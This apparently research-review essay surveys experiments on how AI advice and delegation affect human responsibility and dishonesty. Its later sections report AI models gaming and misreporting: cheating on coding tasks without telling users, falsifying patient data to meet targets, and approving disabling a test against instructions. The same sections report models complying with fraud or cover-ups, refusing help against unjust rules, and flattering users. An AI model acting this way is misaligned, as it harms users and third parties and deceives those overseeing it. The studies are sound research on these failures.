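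The hotel participants always had a real alternative, yet they felt less responsible when the manager played down their freedom. If both results hold, people's sense of responsibility depends both on how much freedom they have and on what an employer tells them about it. The hotel participants also shifted responsibility to an authority, whereas drone participants with only one available action rated the drone's developer no more responsible than other participants did. A drone operator who fails to prevent a crash has not chosen to wrong anybody, so the drone experiment can show when people feel responsible but not whether they use a system as an excuse.

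Restricting participants to one action did lead to better decisions than giving them more. This was because the system greyed out actions it had classed as unsafe, and it was always right until a final round in which every action led to a crash. Participants with two actions did no better than those with six. In that task, an employer could get better decisions or an operator who felt fully responsible, but not both.

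In *The dark side of experiencing job autonomy*, Lu, Brockner and colleagues found that people who experienced more autonomy behaved more unethically because they felt less constrained by rules. The effect was weaker among people who cared more about having autonomy. In an article, Columbia Business School describes job autonomy as freedom to decide when, where and how to work, and reports that the research included laboratory studies and field studies of employees in Israel.

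This seems to contradict the hotel result, but the two kinds of freedom may free people from different things. Employees can more easily cheat customers when they escape the rules that protect them, but can more easily treat customers well when they are free to question a system that offers profitable but unfair replies. If that is right, the insurer should not loosen or tighten every control on its claims handlers together. It could let them pay a claim against the program's recommendation without any paperwork, but require a colleague's agreement before they refuse one that the program would pay. No published simulation has yet tested this kind of uneven rule against a uniform one.

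### Approving discriminatory recommendations

Ebrahimi and Matt (2024), in *Not seeing the (moral) forest for the trees?*, studied why employees approve discriminatory recommendations from data analytics software. In two online experiments, they found that three of Bandura's mechanisms made approval easier: advantageous comparison, displacement of responsibility and dehumanisation. For example, a marketing employee might approve an unfair set of offers because they think a competitor's are worse, or that the software chose who would get them.

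Mensch and Ochasi did not include advantageous comparison among the mechanisms they mainly expected AI to activate, and this result is a reason to add it. In an earlier work in progress, Ebrahimi, Ghasemaghaei and Hassanein proposed euphemistic labelling as another mechanism by which analytics leads to discriminatory marketing decisions, but it is not among the three that the later experiments confirmed.

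More complex tasks generally strengthened the mechanisms of moral disengagement, but the effect on dehumanisation depended on what made the task complex. Dehumanisation rose when the data covered more people and fell when the data contained richer information about them.

Lengthening the list and adding details about each person both give an employee more to take in, so mental overload alone can't explain why their effects differ. More likely, each person becomes a smaller part of the task as the list grows, while personal details make it harder to see someone as an entry in a table. This fits the effect of humanising descriptions in Bandura's shock experiment.

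The worst arrangement for the insurer would be a page of sixty claims, each with a name and a score, above a button marked "Approve all recommendations". Opening the claims one at a time, with the policyholder's letter at the top, should make dehumanisation less likely, but it may not weaken the other mechanisms. Complexity generally strengthened those, so an employee who has to read a long letter and a surveyor's report might see the policyholder as a person and still be glad to let the program decide. Some details may also make it easier to blame the policyholder, such as a record that she has claimed twice before.

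Ebrahimi and Matt also conclude that the user's expertise remains critical when software supplies recommendations. They drew on the theory of technology dominance, which holds that inexperienced people are more likely to rely on a decision aid instead of their own judgement. Expertise could help a claims handler notice that a recommendation is unfair, and could also give them less reason to trust the program over their own judgement. Only the second effect has much to do with moral disengagement, because a novice who doesn't notice the unfairness has no need to justify going along with it.

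It is easier to show that a longer list increases dehumanisation than to show that dehumanisation causes approval, because researchers can set the list's length but can't directly set how a participant thinks about the people on it. Approving an unfair recommendation may also lead participants to dehumanise the people it harms.

### A risk score as a warning

Software can also warn people against a choice. *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers' Ethical Decision-Making* (Domin and Klawitter, 2025) tested a warning on 955 adults with business management experience. Each imagined working for a company that builds AI systems and deciding whether to let a client use one. The company had already spent heavily on the system and expected it to benefit the client significantly, so participants had a respectable reason to approve its use.

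Some participants read that the system had "too much ethical risk" and that company policy ruled out such systems. Others read that the system had an AI risk score of 25% and that company policy ruled out any system above 20%. Both groups then rated how likely they were to allow the system, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The average rating was 4.65 without the score and 3.87 with it.

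The difference is statistically significant but modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 58% of the time a randomly chosen manager without a score would be more willing to go ahead than one with a score. On average, both groups were on the unwilling side of the scale's midpoint of 5.5, though Domin and Klawitter describe both as "somewhat likely" to allow the system.

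Their participants also chose a main reason for their decision from a list. In the control conditions, 46.7% said that the risk was close enough to the company's limit, compared with 25.3% in the experimental conditions, where the most common answer was that they needed more context before deciding against the system (32%). Calling a risk "close enough" when the company's own technical team has said it is too high looks like what Bandura called distortion of consequences. A figure of 25% against a limit of 20% may make such distortion harder. But participants gave their reasons after deciding, and Domin and Klawitter did not measure moral disengagement or ask how responsible anyone felt.

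The score may also have had little to do with the result. Participants who saw it received a numerical limit as well, so a precise rule may have been what discouraged them. A colleague's note with the same two numbers might have worked equally well. Domin and Klawitter removed 145 of the original 1,100 participants for failing checks that they had noticed the score or another detail. They describe giving these checks to the experimental groups, so the removals may have made the groups less comparable. (Domin works at IBM, and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab supported the study.)

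Even so, this experiment is a better test of a corrective fact than the die-rolling experiments, which used general appeals to honesty. The risk score showed managers exactly how far the system exceeded a limit they were supposed to enforce. Everyone in the experiment received some kind of warning, so the result suggests that a precise warning works better than a vague one, but it does not show how either compares with no warning.

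Domin and Klawitter then asked about a different system, again with a score of 25%, and varied its purpose. Average willingness to allow it was 3.72 when they named no purpose, 3.79 for screening college applicants, 3.74 for screening job applicants and 3.34 for screening people for government benefits. These differences were not statistically significant. The system's purpose also made no significant difference in any of five further scenarios, each based on a principle for responsible AI from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

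Managers who saw a risk score were about equally reluctant whatever the system was for. Domin and Klawitter take this to mean that a score has a consistent effect across uses with similar levels of risk, but the comparison can't show that because every participant in this part of the study saw a score. To find out whether the score matters more in hiring than in benefits, the researchers would have needed managers in each group who decided without one.

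## Who is held responsible when advice leads to harm

Suppose an audit finds that an insurer refused hundreds of valid claims on its program's recommendation. The employee who confirmed the refusals may feel entirely to blame or hardly to blame at all, and policyholders, managers and jurors may disagree. Only the employee's own feelings bear directly on moral disengagement. Other people's leniency could still matter, because an employee who expects them to accept "the system recommended it" may find the excuse easier to believe.

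### Sharing a mistake with a machine or a colleague

Nyilasy and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,801 participants to test their prediction that people accept more responsibility when working with an AI system than with another person. In the first, 302 people imagined assessing loan applications at a bank, either with an AI system or with a colleague. They then read that customers had complained of discrimination and that an audit had found their team responsible, but they were not told which member had caused the problem. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the teammate's) to 100 (all their own).

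Participants with an AI teammate assigned themselves an average of 47.81 out of 100 for responsibility, compared with 40.81 for those with a colleague. The difference is small, at 0.24 standard deviations, and both groups still put more than half the responsibility on the teammate. Answers also varied more in the AI group, with a standard deviation of 33 compared with 24. Answers spread evenly across the slider would give about 29, so many people in the AI group must have placed most of the blame on either the AI or themselves, a split that can't be seen from the average alone.

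The later experiments found larger differences, of 0.40 to 0.71 standard deviations. The table shows the average share of responsibility that participants gave to the person.

| Mistake | Person judged | Beside an AI system | Beside a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first experiment) | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client information | An employee | about 65 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
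| Loans beyond clients' means | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | A stranger called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. Participants judged themselves less harshly than they judged Jo, by a similar amount whether the teammate was a machine or a person.

In the second experiment, participants also rated which teammate had more freedom to decide how to do the work. On a scale where 50 meant equal freedom, they rated the human at about 71 when paired with an AI system and about 53 when paired with another human. Perceived freedom statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in responsibility. Participants also thought that the AI system had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain the difference in responsibility. Participants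 rated freedom after assigning responsibility and may have made the second answer fit the first, which weakens the evidence on freedom.

In the second experiment, participants used one of the three sliders to indicate who should take most of the punishment. It is hard to punish an AI system, so this question would push the score towards the human whatever participants thought about fault. This may partly explain why the difference was so much larger than in the first experiment, which had a single question about responsibility.

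A slider also measures how people divide responsibility, not how much they feel. Someone who thinks that nobody did much wrong, and that a machine can't be responsible for anything, could assign themselves 100% of the responsibility without feeling guilty. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments (publish their plans beforehand). The mistakes were also imaginary. Participants had not knowingly done anything wrong, so they had nothing to excuse, and accepting the blame had no consequences for them.

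### Advice to do something questionable

*Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports experiments with more than 400 managers, who knew they were deciding whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates to make recruitment more effective. Managers took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation when an algorithm had recommended using the information than when the human resources department had. In scenarios that broke no ethical norm, the source of the recommendation made no difference.

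The university's explanation is that managers can assume recruitment specialists know better and must have had good grounds, whereas nobody thinks an algorithm has made a moral judgement. It also suggests that managers who can't share the blame may decide more carefully. That is plausible, but the reported result is about how responsible managers felt, not whether they protected the candidates' data.

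The result may also have less to do with machines than it appears, because a human resources department usually has some authority over recruitment, and a manager can reasonably expect it to know the law on candidates' data. The managers might have taken just as much responsibility after advice from a colleague with no such standing. For the insurance employee, the equivalent of the human resources department would be the legal team rather than an ordinary colleague.

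Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, studied whether managers take advice to improve their decisions or to share responsibility for them. Experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms, according to *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* This suggests that managers expect less protection from blame when they follow an algorithm's advice. An employee whose insurer has already installed an advisory program can't choose between the two.

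Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga (2025), in *How Leaders' Morality Influences Their Responsibility Perceptions When Relying on Algorithmic Advice*, start from the finding that people who follow such advice take more responsibility for successes and shift the blame for failures. This is compatible with the results of Nyilasy and colleagues, who looked only at failures and compared two kinds of teammate. A person could take less responsibility for a failure than for a success, and still take more than they would have when working with a colleague.

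Passlack and colleagues used imagined scenarios to study how this pattern is affected by a leader's moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to their self-image. Bandura's theory could support a prediction in either direction. A leader who cares strongly about being moral should expect more guilt over a harmful decision, which might make them own up to it or give them a stronger reason to find an excuse.

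### How observers judge people who follow advice

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* tested whether advice protects people from punishment, using real choices and real money. Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice from a person or the language model GPT-4 recommending one of the options. Then 633 Americans evaluated such choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

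Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 when the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Selfish choices made after selfish advice drew almost the same punishment whether the advice came from GPT-4 (4.33 points) or a person (4.35 points).

Bad advice reduced the punishment for selfish choices by about a fifth. Some of this reduction may reflect approval of following advice in general, because evaluators also punished generous choices slightly less when those choices followed advice than when they went against it. But following advice reduced the punishment for selfish choices over three times as much. Each evaluator judged all ten combinations of choice and advice, which drew attention to the contrast between them. A manager who hears about only one refused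 claim might give the recommendation less weight.

Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the adviser's share averaged 35.74 out of 100 for GPT-4 and 37.79 for a person. Evaluators therefore held decision-makers slightly more responsible for following a machine, as Nyilasy and colleagues would predict, but did not spend more of their own money to punish them. The researchers treated these ratings as exploratory.

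*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), an MIT study, examined apparently racially biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision, assigning about as much responsibility as when a human had advised. They also expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields, so they probably weren't lenient because they thought the decision-maker was wise to trust one.

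Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, found no evidence that following an algorithm's advice protects a judge from blame. Their American respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The judge had decided alone, or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. In the first study, respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm slightly more than one who had decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. In a second study with new respondents, the difference was not significant. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm.

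Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they assigned to the judge. Ozer and colleagues could detect this because they asked about each party separately, whereas a slider lets people assign more responsibility to one party only by assigning less to another. They also found some evidence that respondents blamed the judge more if they thought that following the algorithm meant giving up the duty to use independent judgement. An employee who tells a regulator "I just went with the score" could therefore attract more blame.

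The two sets of results may differ because one concerns apparent prejudice and the other a prediction that went wrong. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* attributes the weaker outrage to the belief that machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced. If a hiring manager rejects a Black applicant on an algorithm's recommendation, an observer may similarly conclude that the manager isn't racist and was only following a score. The drunk-driving case gives observers no reason to suspect the judge of a bad motive, so there is no such suspicion for the algorithm's advice to reduce. On this account, observers in the MIT study changed their minds about why the person acted, without necessarily accepting that the algorithm made the decision.

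The law limits who can be held responsible, because an AI system can't be sued. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 American mock jurors scenarios in which generative AI had contributed to harm, such as the loss of a company's data. Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 69 (36%) gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then told jurors that the system could not legally bear any fault and had them divide it again.

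One juror assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Without the system, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell even though the system was its own. In 71 of the 97 cases in which jurors blamed the AI system, at least part of the system's share went to the victim or user, although the company could have taken it all. Many of these jurors scaled up everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame going to the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases.

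This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. An employee who expects some of the blame to fall on the program may find that a court assigns that share to the employee instead. The comparison is loose because the users in these scenarios had prompted an AI system and were not following an employer's recommendation.

### Why the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Nobody in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments worked alone, whereas the MIT study and Wolff's milder dilemmas compared people with and without advice, and found less responsibility with it. The punishment experiment suggests that these results are compatible, since selfish advice from either source reduced punishment by the same modest amount. The drunk-driving studies are an exception, because advice from any source failed to reduce the blame.

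People may also seem more willing to accept blame for an imaginary mistake than they would be for a real one. In the die-rolling experiment, where lying earned real money, the source of the advice made no difference to how people divided responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people who tend to present themselves favourably did not answer differently from others, which makes it less likely that participants were trying to look good. But this doesn't show what participants would do if admitting fault could cost them a bonus.

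Uncertainty about who made the mistake can't be the whole explanation. The Poznań managers faced a deliberate choice and still took more responsibility after advice from an algorithm. People who lied about a die roll also acted deliberately, but they showed no such pattern. The human resources department's authority could explain the difference, and so could the fact that only the die-rollers had money at stake.

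Freedom to decide explains more. The hotel workers in Jolly and colleagues' study and the drone operators in Faas and colleagues' study felt less responsible when they seemed to have little or no choice. The drone operators with only one available action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. In Nyilasy and colleagues' study, participants faced no such restriction, but their AI teammate seemed to have little freedom. All three results are consistent with people assigning responsibility to whoever seems able to have acted differently.

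*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* also supports this rule. When one party told the other to make money and the other decided to do it by hacking bank accounts, participants blamed the hacker more, whether that was the AI system or the human.

But people may judge a machine's autonomy in whatever way suits them. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked 391 Americans to imagine that either they or someone called Alex had set a self-driving car to "Assertive" mode and that it had hit a pedestrian. Participants judged themselves slightly less harshly than Alex. They also rated the car as more capable of perceiving and acting for itself when it was theirs (3.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it was Alex's (3.5). The car was identical in both cases, so some participants may have rated it as more autonomous to shift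 blame onto it. Nyilasy and colleagues treat perceived autonomy as a cause of responsibility judgements, but if so, it is also partly an excuse.

Dong and Bocian's second study used an AI adviser. Its 587 participants imagined that they, or someone called Riley, had $10 to share with a stranger. Some read that the person kept $8 after an AI system called Delphi had judged this split either ethical or unethical. They then rated how good or bad the person should feel and how much praise or blame they deserved, from −50 to 50.

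| Delphi's verdict on keeping $8 | Judging oneself | Judging Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants judged themselves less harshly than they judged Riley when Delphi had approved of the selfish choice, and more harshly when it had disapproved. One of the two ratings, how bad a person should feel about what they did, comes close to what Bandura meant by self-sanction. Delphi's approval appears to have weakened self-sanction, and its disapproval to have strengthened it. The study did not include a human adviser or a group without advice, so it can't show how much of this was due to Delphi being a machine.

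Participants judged Riley more harshly for a selfish choice that Delphi had approved than for one it had condemned, but evaluators in the punishment experiment were more lenient when bad advice had come first. Perhaps the results differ because letting a machine settle an ethical question looks worse than following its suggestion about points, but neither experiment tested this.

Dong and Bocian think that participants excused themselves by transferring responsibility to Delphi. But they inferred this from whether participants' choices agreed with Delphi's verdict, and did not measure responsibility in this study. A simpler explanation is that participants took the word "ethical" as a reason to think that keeping $8 was acceptable. That would be justification, which the die-rolling results also supported over displacement. It would also explain how someone could accept full responsibility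 when advised by a machine and still feel little guilt. The insurance employee, for example, might sincerely say that the decision was their own and that the program agreed it was fair.

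## Experiments on handing the decision to a machine

A chatbot that suggests how to answer a customer can often send the answer too, so asking for advice can easily turn into delegation. People who delegate do not have to do the wrong thing themselves, and if the machine accepts a vague goal, they do not have to say what the wrong thing is either. Experiments on delegation show how far people go when they have to do neither, but not how much of this wrongdoing would occur if the machine only gave advice.

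### Reporting die rolls through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the first, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35 for everyone, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. The researchers knew who had lied because the rolls appeared on the screen.

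Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program report for them. The table shows how they instructed the program and how many were honest.

| Method | What participants did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| Rules | Chose which number the program should report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Examples | Trained the program on one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
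| Goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

In a second study, 801 people each had one of the same four methods, but could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half did so with each method. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as people who had to delegate, so there is little sign that people chose to delegate through the vaguer methods in order to cheat.

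The honesty rate for the dial needs careful interpretation because only one of the seven positions counted as honest. Even the position next to "maximize accuracy" counted as partial cheating. If participants had set the dial at random, 14% would have been honest, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Participants did not choose at random, though. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the research, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants chose maximum profit. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

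The smaller drop, from 95% to 75%, is harder to explain. A participant who sets a program to report a six whenever the die shows a two has spelled out the lie, so vagueness can't be the reason. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this result. Participants may have felt that a lie was less their own when a program reported it, or they may have taken a form with a choice of number for each face to mean that any number was acceptable.

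### What a vague instruction hides

Köbis and colleagues think cheating is morally uncomfortable because people have to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. A vague instruction lets people avoid that discomfort because they never ask for a lie. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

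The dial was vague in two ways. Participants did not know exactly what the program would do, and the label "maximize profit" did not mention cheating. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested these separately with 788 people, who all used the dial. Half could see a table of what the program would report at each setting, and half had a dial that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating" instead of from accuracy to profit.

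Knowing what the program would do did not reduce cheating. People who had the table used it, trying an average of 7.5 settings compared with 2.8 among those without it, and they predicted their payments more accurately. But 27% of them chose the maximum setting, compared with 24% of the others. This makes it unlikely that most of the cheating in the earlier studies came from people who misunderstood the dial.

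The labels made a large difference to what participants asked for, even though the program did the same thing in both cases. With the neutral labels, 11% chose full honesty and 31% chose the maximum. With the moral labels, 30% chose full honesty and 20% chose the maximum. This supports Bandura's decision to list euphemistic labelling as a mechanism, against the critics who wanted to remove it.

Alternatively, some participants may have sincerely thought that "maximize profit" was an allowed setting in a paid game, which the word "cheating" would have ruled out. People who saw the neutral labels did rate high settings as more morally permissible, but this is equally consistent with an excuse and an honest misunderstanding. The fifth who chose "maximize cheating" evidently did not need a euphemism to choose that setting.

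### Disengagement or cheaper cheating

Delegation could increase cheating without any moral disengagement, which would require a change in how people judge themselves. Turning a dial once takes less effort than entering ten false numbers. It is also safer, because a recorded request for profit doesn't prove that the person wanted the machine to lie. People tend to report more honestly when the roll appears on a screen than when they roll in private, so some of the 95% who reported honestly may have done so mainly to avoid being caught.

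Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility at the end of their studies but could find no "clear interpretation" of the answers. Engelmann and colleagues found low guilt in all their groups, whatever the labels and whether or not people had the table. Low guilt could mean that participants had successfully disengaged, or that they never thought taking a few extra pence from a research budget was wrong.

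As in the experiments with advice, guilt ratings taken afterwards compare groups that lied to different extents, so it would be better to ask beforehand. Before participants saw any dial or form, researchers could ask them whether it is wrong to report a six after rolling a two. They could then assign each person a method at random and ask how guilty they would feel about receiving 60 cents for rolls worth 35. If, among people who had called the lie wrong, those using the dial expected less guilt and cheated more than those reporting their own rolls, that would be good evidence of disengagement. If the dial users expected as much guilt but still cheated more, the dial would only have made cheating easier or safer. Repeating the experiment with private rolls would show how much the results depend on being seen.

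### Involving ChatGPT in a selfish choice

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) comes closer to testing displacement of responsibility. Participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% did it anyway, and they gave away significantly less money.

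People who were generally generous were more likely to involve ChatGPT, as were those who held it more responsible for the transfer. Both results fit Bandura's theory, since someone who would feel bad about keeping the money has more use for an excuse. A control condition used the same procedure with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of ChatGPT's apparent responsibility from the effects of distance and delay.

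Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so cause and effect are uncertain. Some may have already decided to keep more than usual and then looked for a way to feel better about it. They would still have been displacing responsibility, but ChatGPT would not have changed what they gave. Others may have been curious about ChatGPT, and comparing it with an ordinary program does not control for that. Assigning ChatGPT at random would show whether it changes how much people give, but it would also remove the most telling result, that people spent time to get it.

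The finding that people treat ChatGPT as responsible seems to conflict with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that participants took more responsibility when working with an AI system than with a colleague. But those participants had not knowingly done anything wrong, and people may be more willing to believe that a machine can bear responsibility when that belief is useful to them, as Dong and Bocian's participants seemed to be with the self-driving car.

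A machine can also spread responsibility over many people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had participants make choices that would help train an algorithm. Participants chose more selfishly when their own choices made up less of the training data.

Delegating to a machine can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found this in a game where members of a group must give up money to avert a shared loss. This may be because someone who fixes a generous strategy in advance can't back out halfway. If so, the insurance employee might treat policyholders better by setting a fair rule in the morning than by deciding sixty claims one at a time with a bonus in mind.

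### How often machines carry out dishonest requests

People usually instruct a chatbot in ordinary words, as they would a colleague. Köbis and colleagues therefore had 390 people write instructions telling both a chatbot and a person how to report die rolls for them. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is similar to the rate with rules and far below the rate with the dial. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that participants asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the person.

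In a version about tax, 695 people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare it. A 35% tax on declared income went to the Red Cross, so hiding income took money from a charity that most participants supported. On average, participants wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the person to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

The larger difference was in how often the instructions were carried out. The researchers gave them to other people, who earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, and to the language model GPT-4. People carried out 42% of the requests for maximum cheating on the die rolls, and GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax version, the figures were 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4.

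In Köbis and colleagues' tax version, however, people were no more likely than GPT-4 to declare the full income when the writer wanted to declare nothing. Each did so in 35% of cases. The main difference was that people declared part of the income in another 39% of these cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 4%. An employer who replaces staff with software could lose this partial restraint even if the software refuses outright as often as the staff did.

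Köbis and colleagues also tested three safeguards: a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a reminder that a false report is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on false reports. They tried each in two positions, in the background instructions that a developer writes and at the end of the user's message. Without safeguards, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for maximum cheating on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. All six combinations of safeguard and position made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models still mostly cheated, except when the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. In the tax version, the two milder reminders also worked at the end of the user's message, except with Llama.

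Rahwan points out that a user who wants to cheat will not add a prohibition. A company's software could add one automatically, as the researchers did, but the company would have to foresee each kind of cheating.

### Tests of newer models

Those models are now old, and later ones differ widely. A model's response also depends on how serious the wrongdoing is. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports a test of whether 16 models would help a company cover up fraud and violence to protect its profits. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four that resisted, although it had carried out nearly every request to cheat at dice.

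Leaving a dishonest purpose unsaid can ease a user's conscience and also make a machine more likely to comply. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?*, asked 15 models to raise the income on a pay stub from $3,250 to $5,850. The models tried to make the edit in 14% of trials when the user mentioned a loan application, 33% when the user gave no reason, and 66% when the user described the lower figure as a printing error. GPT-6 Astra refused all ten requests that mentioned the loan and attempted all twenty of the others. Claude Fable, Claude Opus and Muse Spark never attempted the edit.

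This was a small test, and the file contained a label marking it as a test document. Correcting a real misprint would also be legitimate, so the higher rates do not prove that the models helped with fraud. (Some of the researchers have ties to companies that work on detecting forgeries.)

A user who sets only a goal may get dishonesty without asking for it. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 40 tasks in which breaking a rule would help them reach a target. One task was to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others and called the changes data corrections.

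Li and colleagues wrote each task in two ways, one demanding the result and the other only describing it as desirable. Serious violations occurred in about 33% of runs with the demand and 29% without it, averaged over the 12 models. The overall rate was zero for Claude Opus 4.7, 21% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for Grok 4.20. A manager who sets such a target with no reason to suspect falsification has done nothing that needs excusing, but one who suspects it and avoids checking resembles the superiors Bandura described, who only hint at what they want.

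A machine that cheats on a task may not clearly tell the user. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120, though it had rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas. The three models that cheated gave the user a clear explanation of the problem in only 27% of the cases in which they cheated.

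Stricter refusals might also deny help to an employee trying to get round an unfair rule to pay a valid claim. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models declined to help with about 75% of requests to get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

The strongest recent models resist most open pressure. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), they passed at least 93% of tests of refusing unsafe requests and reporting misconduct, while models with freely downloadable weights resisted the pressure in 75% of tests. Some models gave way when a teammate had already broken a rule and asked only for approval. Claude Opus three times approved switching off a faulty software test that its instructions told it not to touch, though it always refused when switching off a check could hurt someone.

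## Chatbots that take the user's side

After refusing the burst-pipe claim, the insurance employee might describe the case to a chatbot and ask whether they did anything wrong. The chatbot would have only the employee's account. Many people ask chatbots for advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of single adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice.

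Their article in the journal Science is about social sycophancy, a chatbot's excessive affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image. Earlier research on sycophancy mostly examined whether models agree with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A socially sycophantic reply may even contradict the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that they did what was right for them, it has rejected their statement but still taken their side.

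### How often chatbots endorse what users did

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the top-rated reply was that they were.
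- 6,560 sentences in which people mention doing or planning something harmful, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

For the first and third collections, GPT-4o classified each reply as explicitly endorsing the user's action, explicitly criticising it, implicitly endorsing it, or neutral. The researchers discarded the last two kinds because human annotators could not reliably tell them apart. The endorsement rate is therefore

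explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit criticisms).

On the general requests, people endorsed users 39% of the time. The models did so 87% of the time on average, more than twice as often, with individual rates from 77% to 94%. The article's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans, is therefore a difference in percentage points. A 49 percent increase over the human rate would be only about 58%.

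These rates leave out most of the replies. The counts in the appendices to the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, make it possible to put them back:

| Replies to general requests | People | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorse the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly criticise it | 19% | 3% |
| Neither | 68% | 72% |

The models praised users about twice as often as people did and criticised them about a sixth as often, and much of the difference between the models and people comes from the models criticising less.

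The size of the gap also depends on how researchers classify the replies. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and slightly revised instructions to classify human answers to samples of the same requests. They found that humans endorsed the user 51% to 53% of the time, well above the original 39%.

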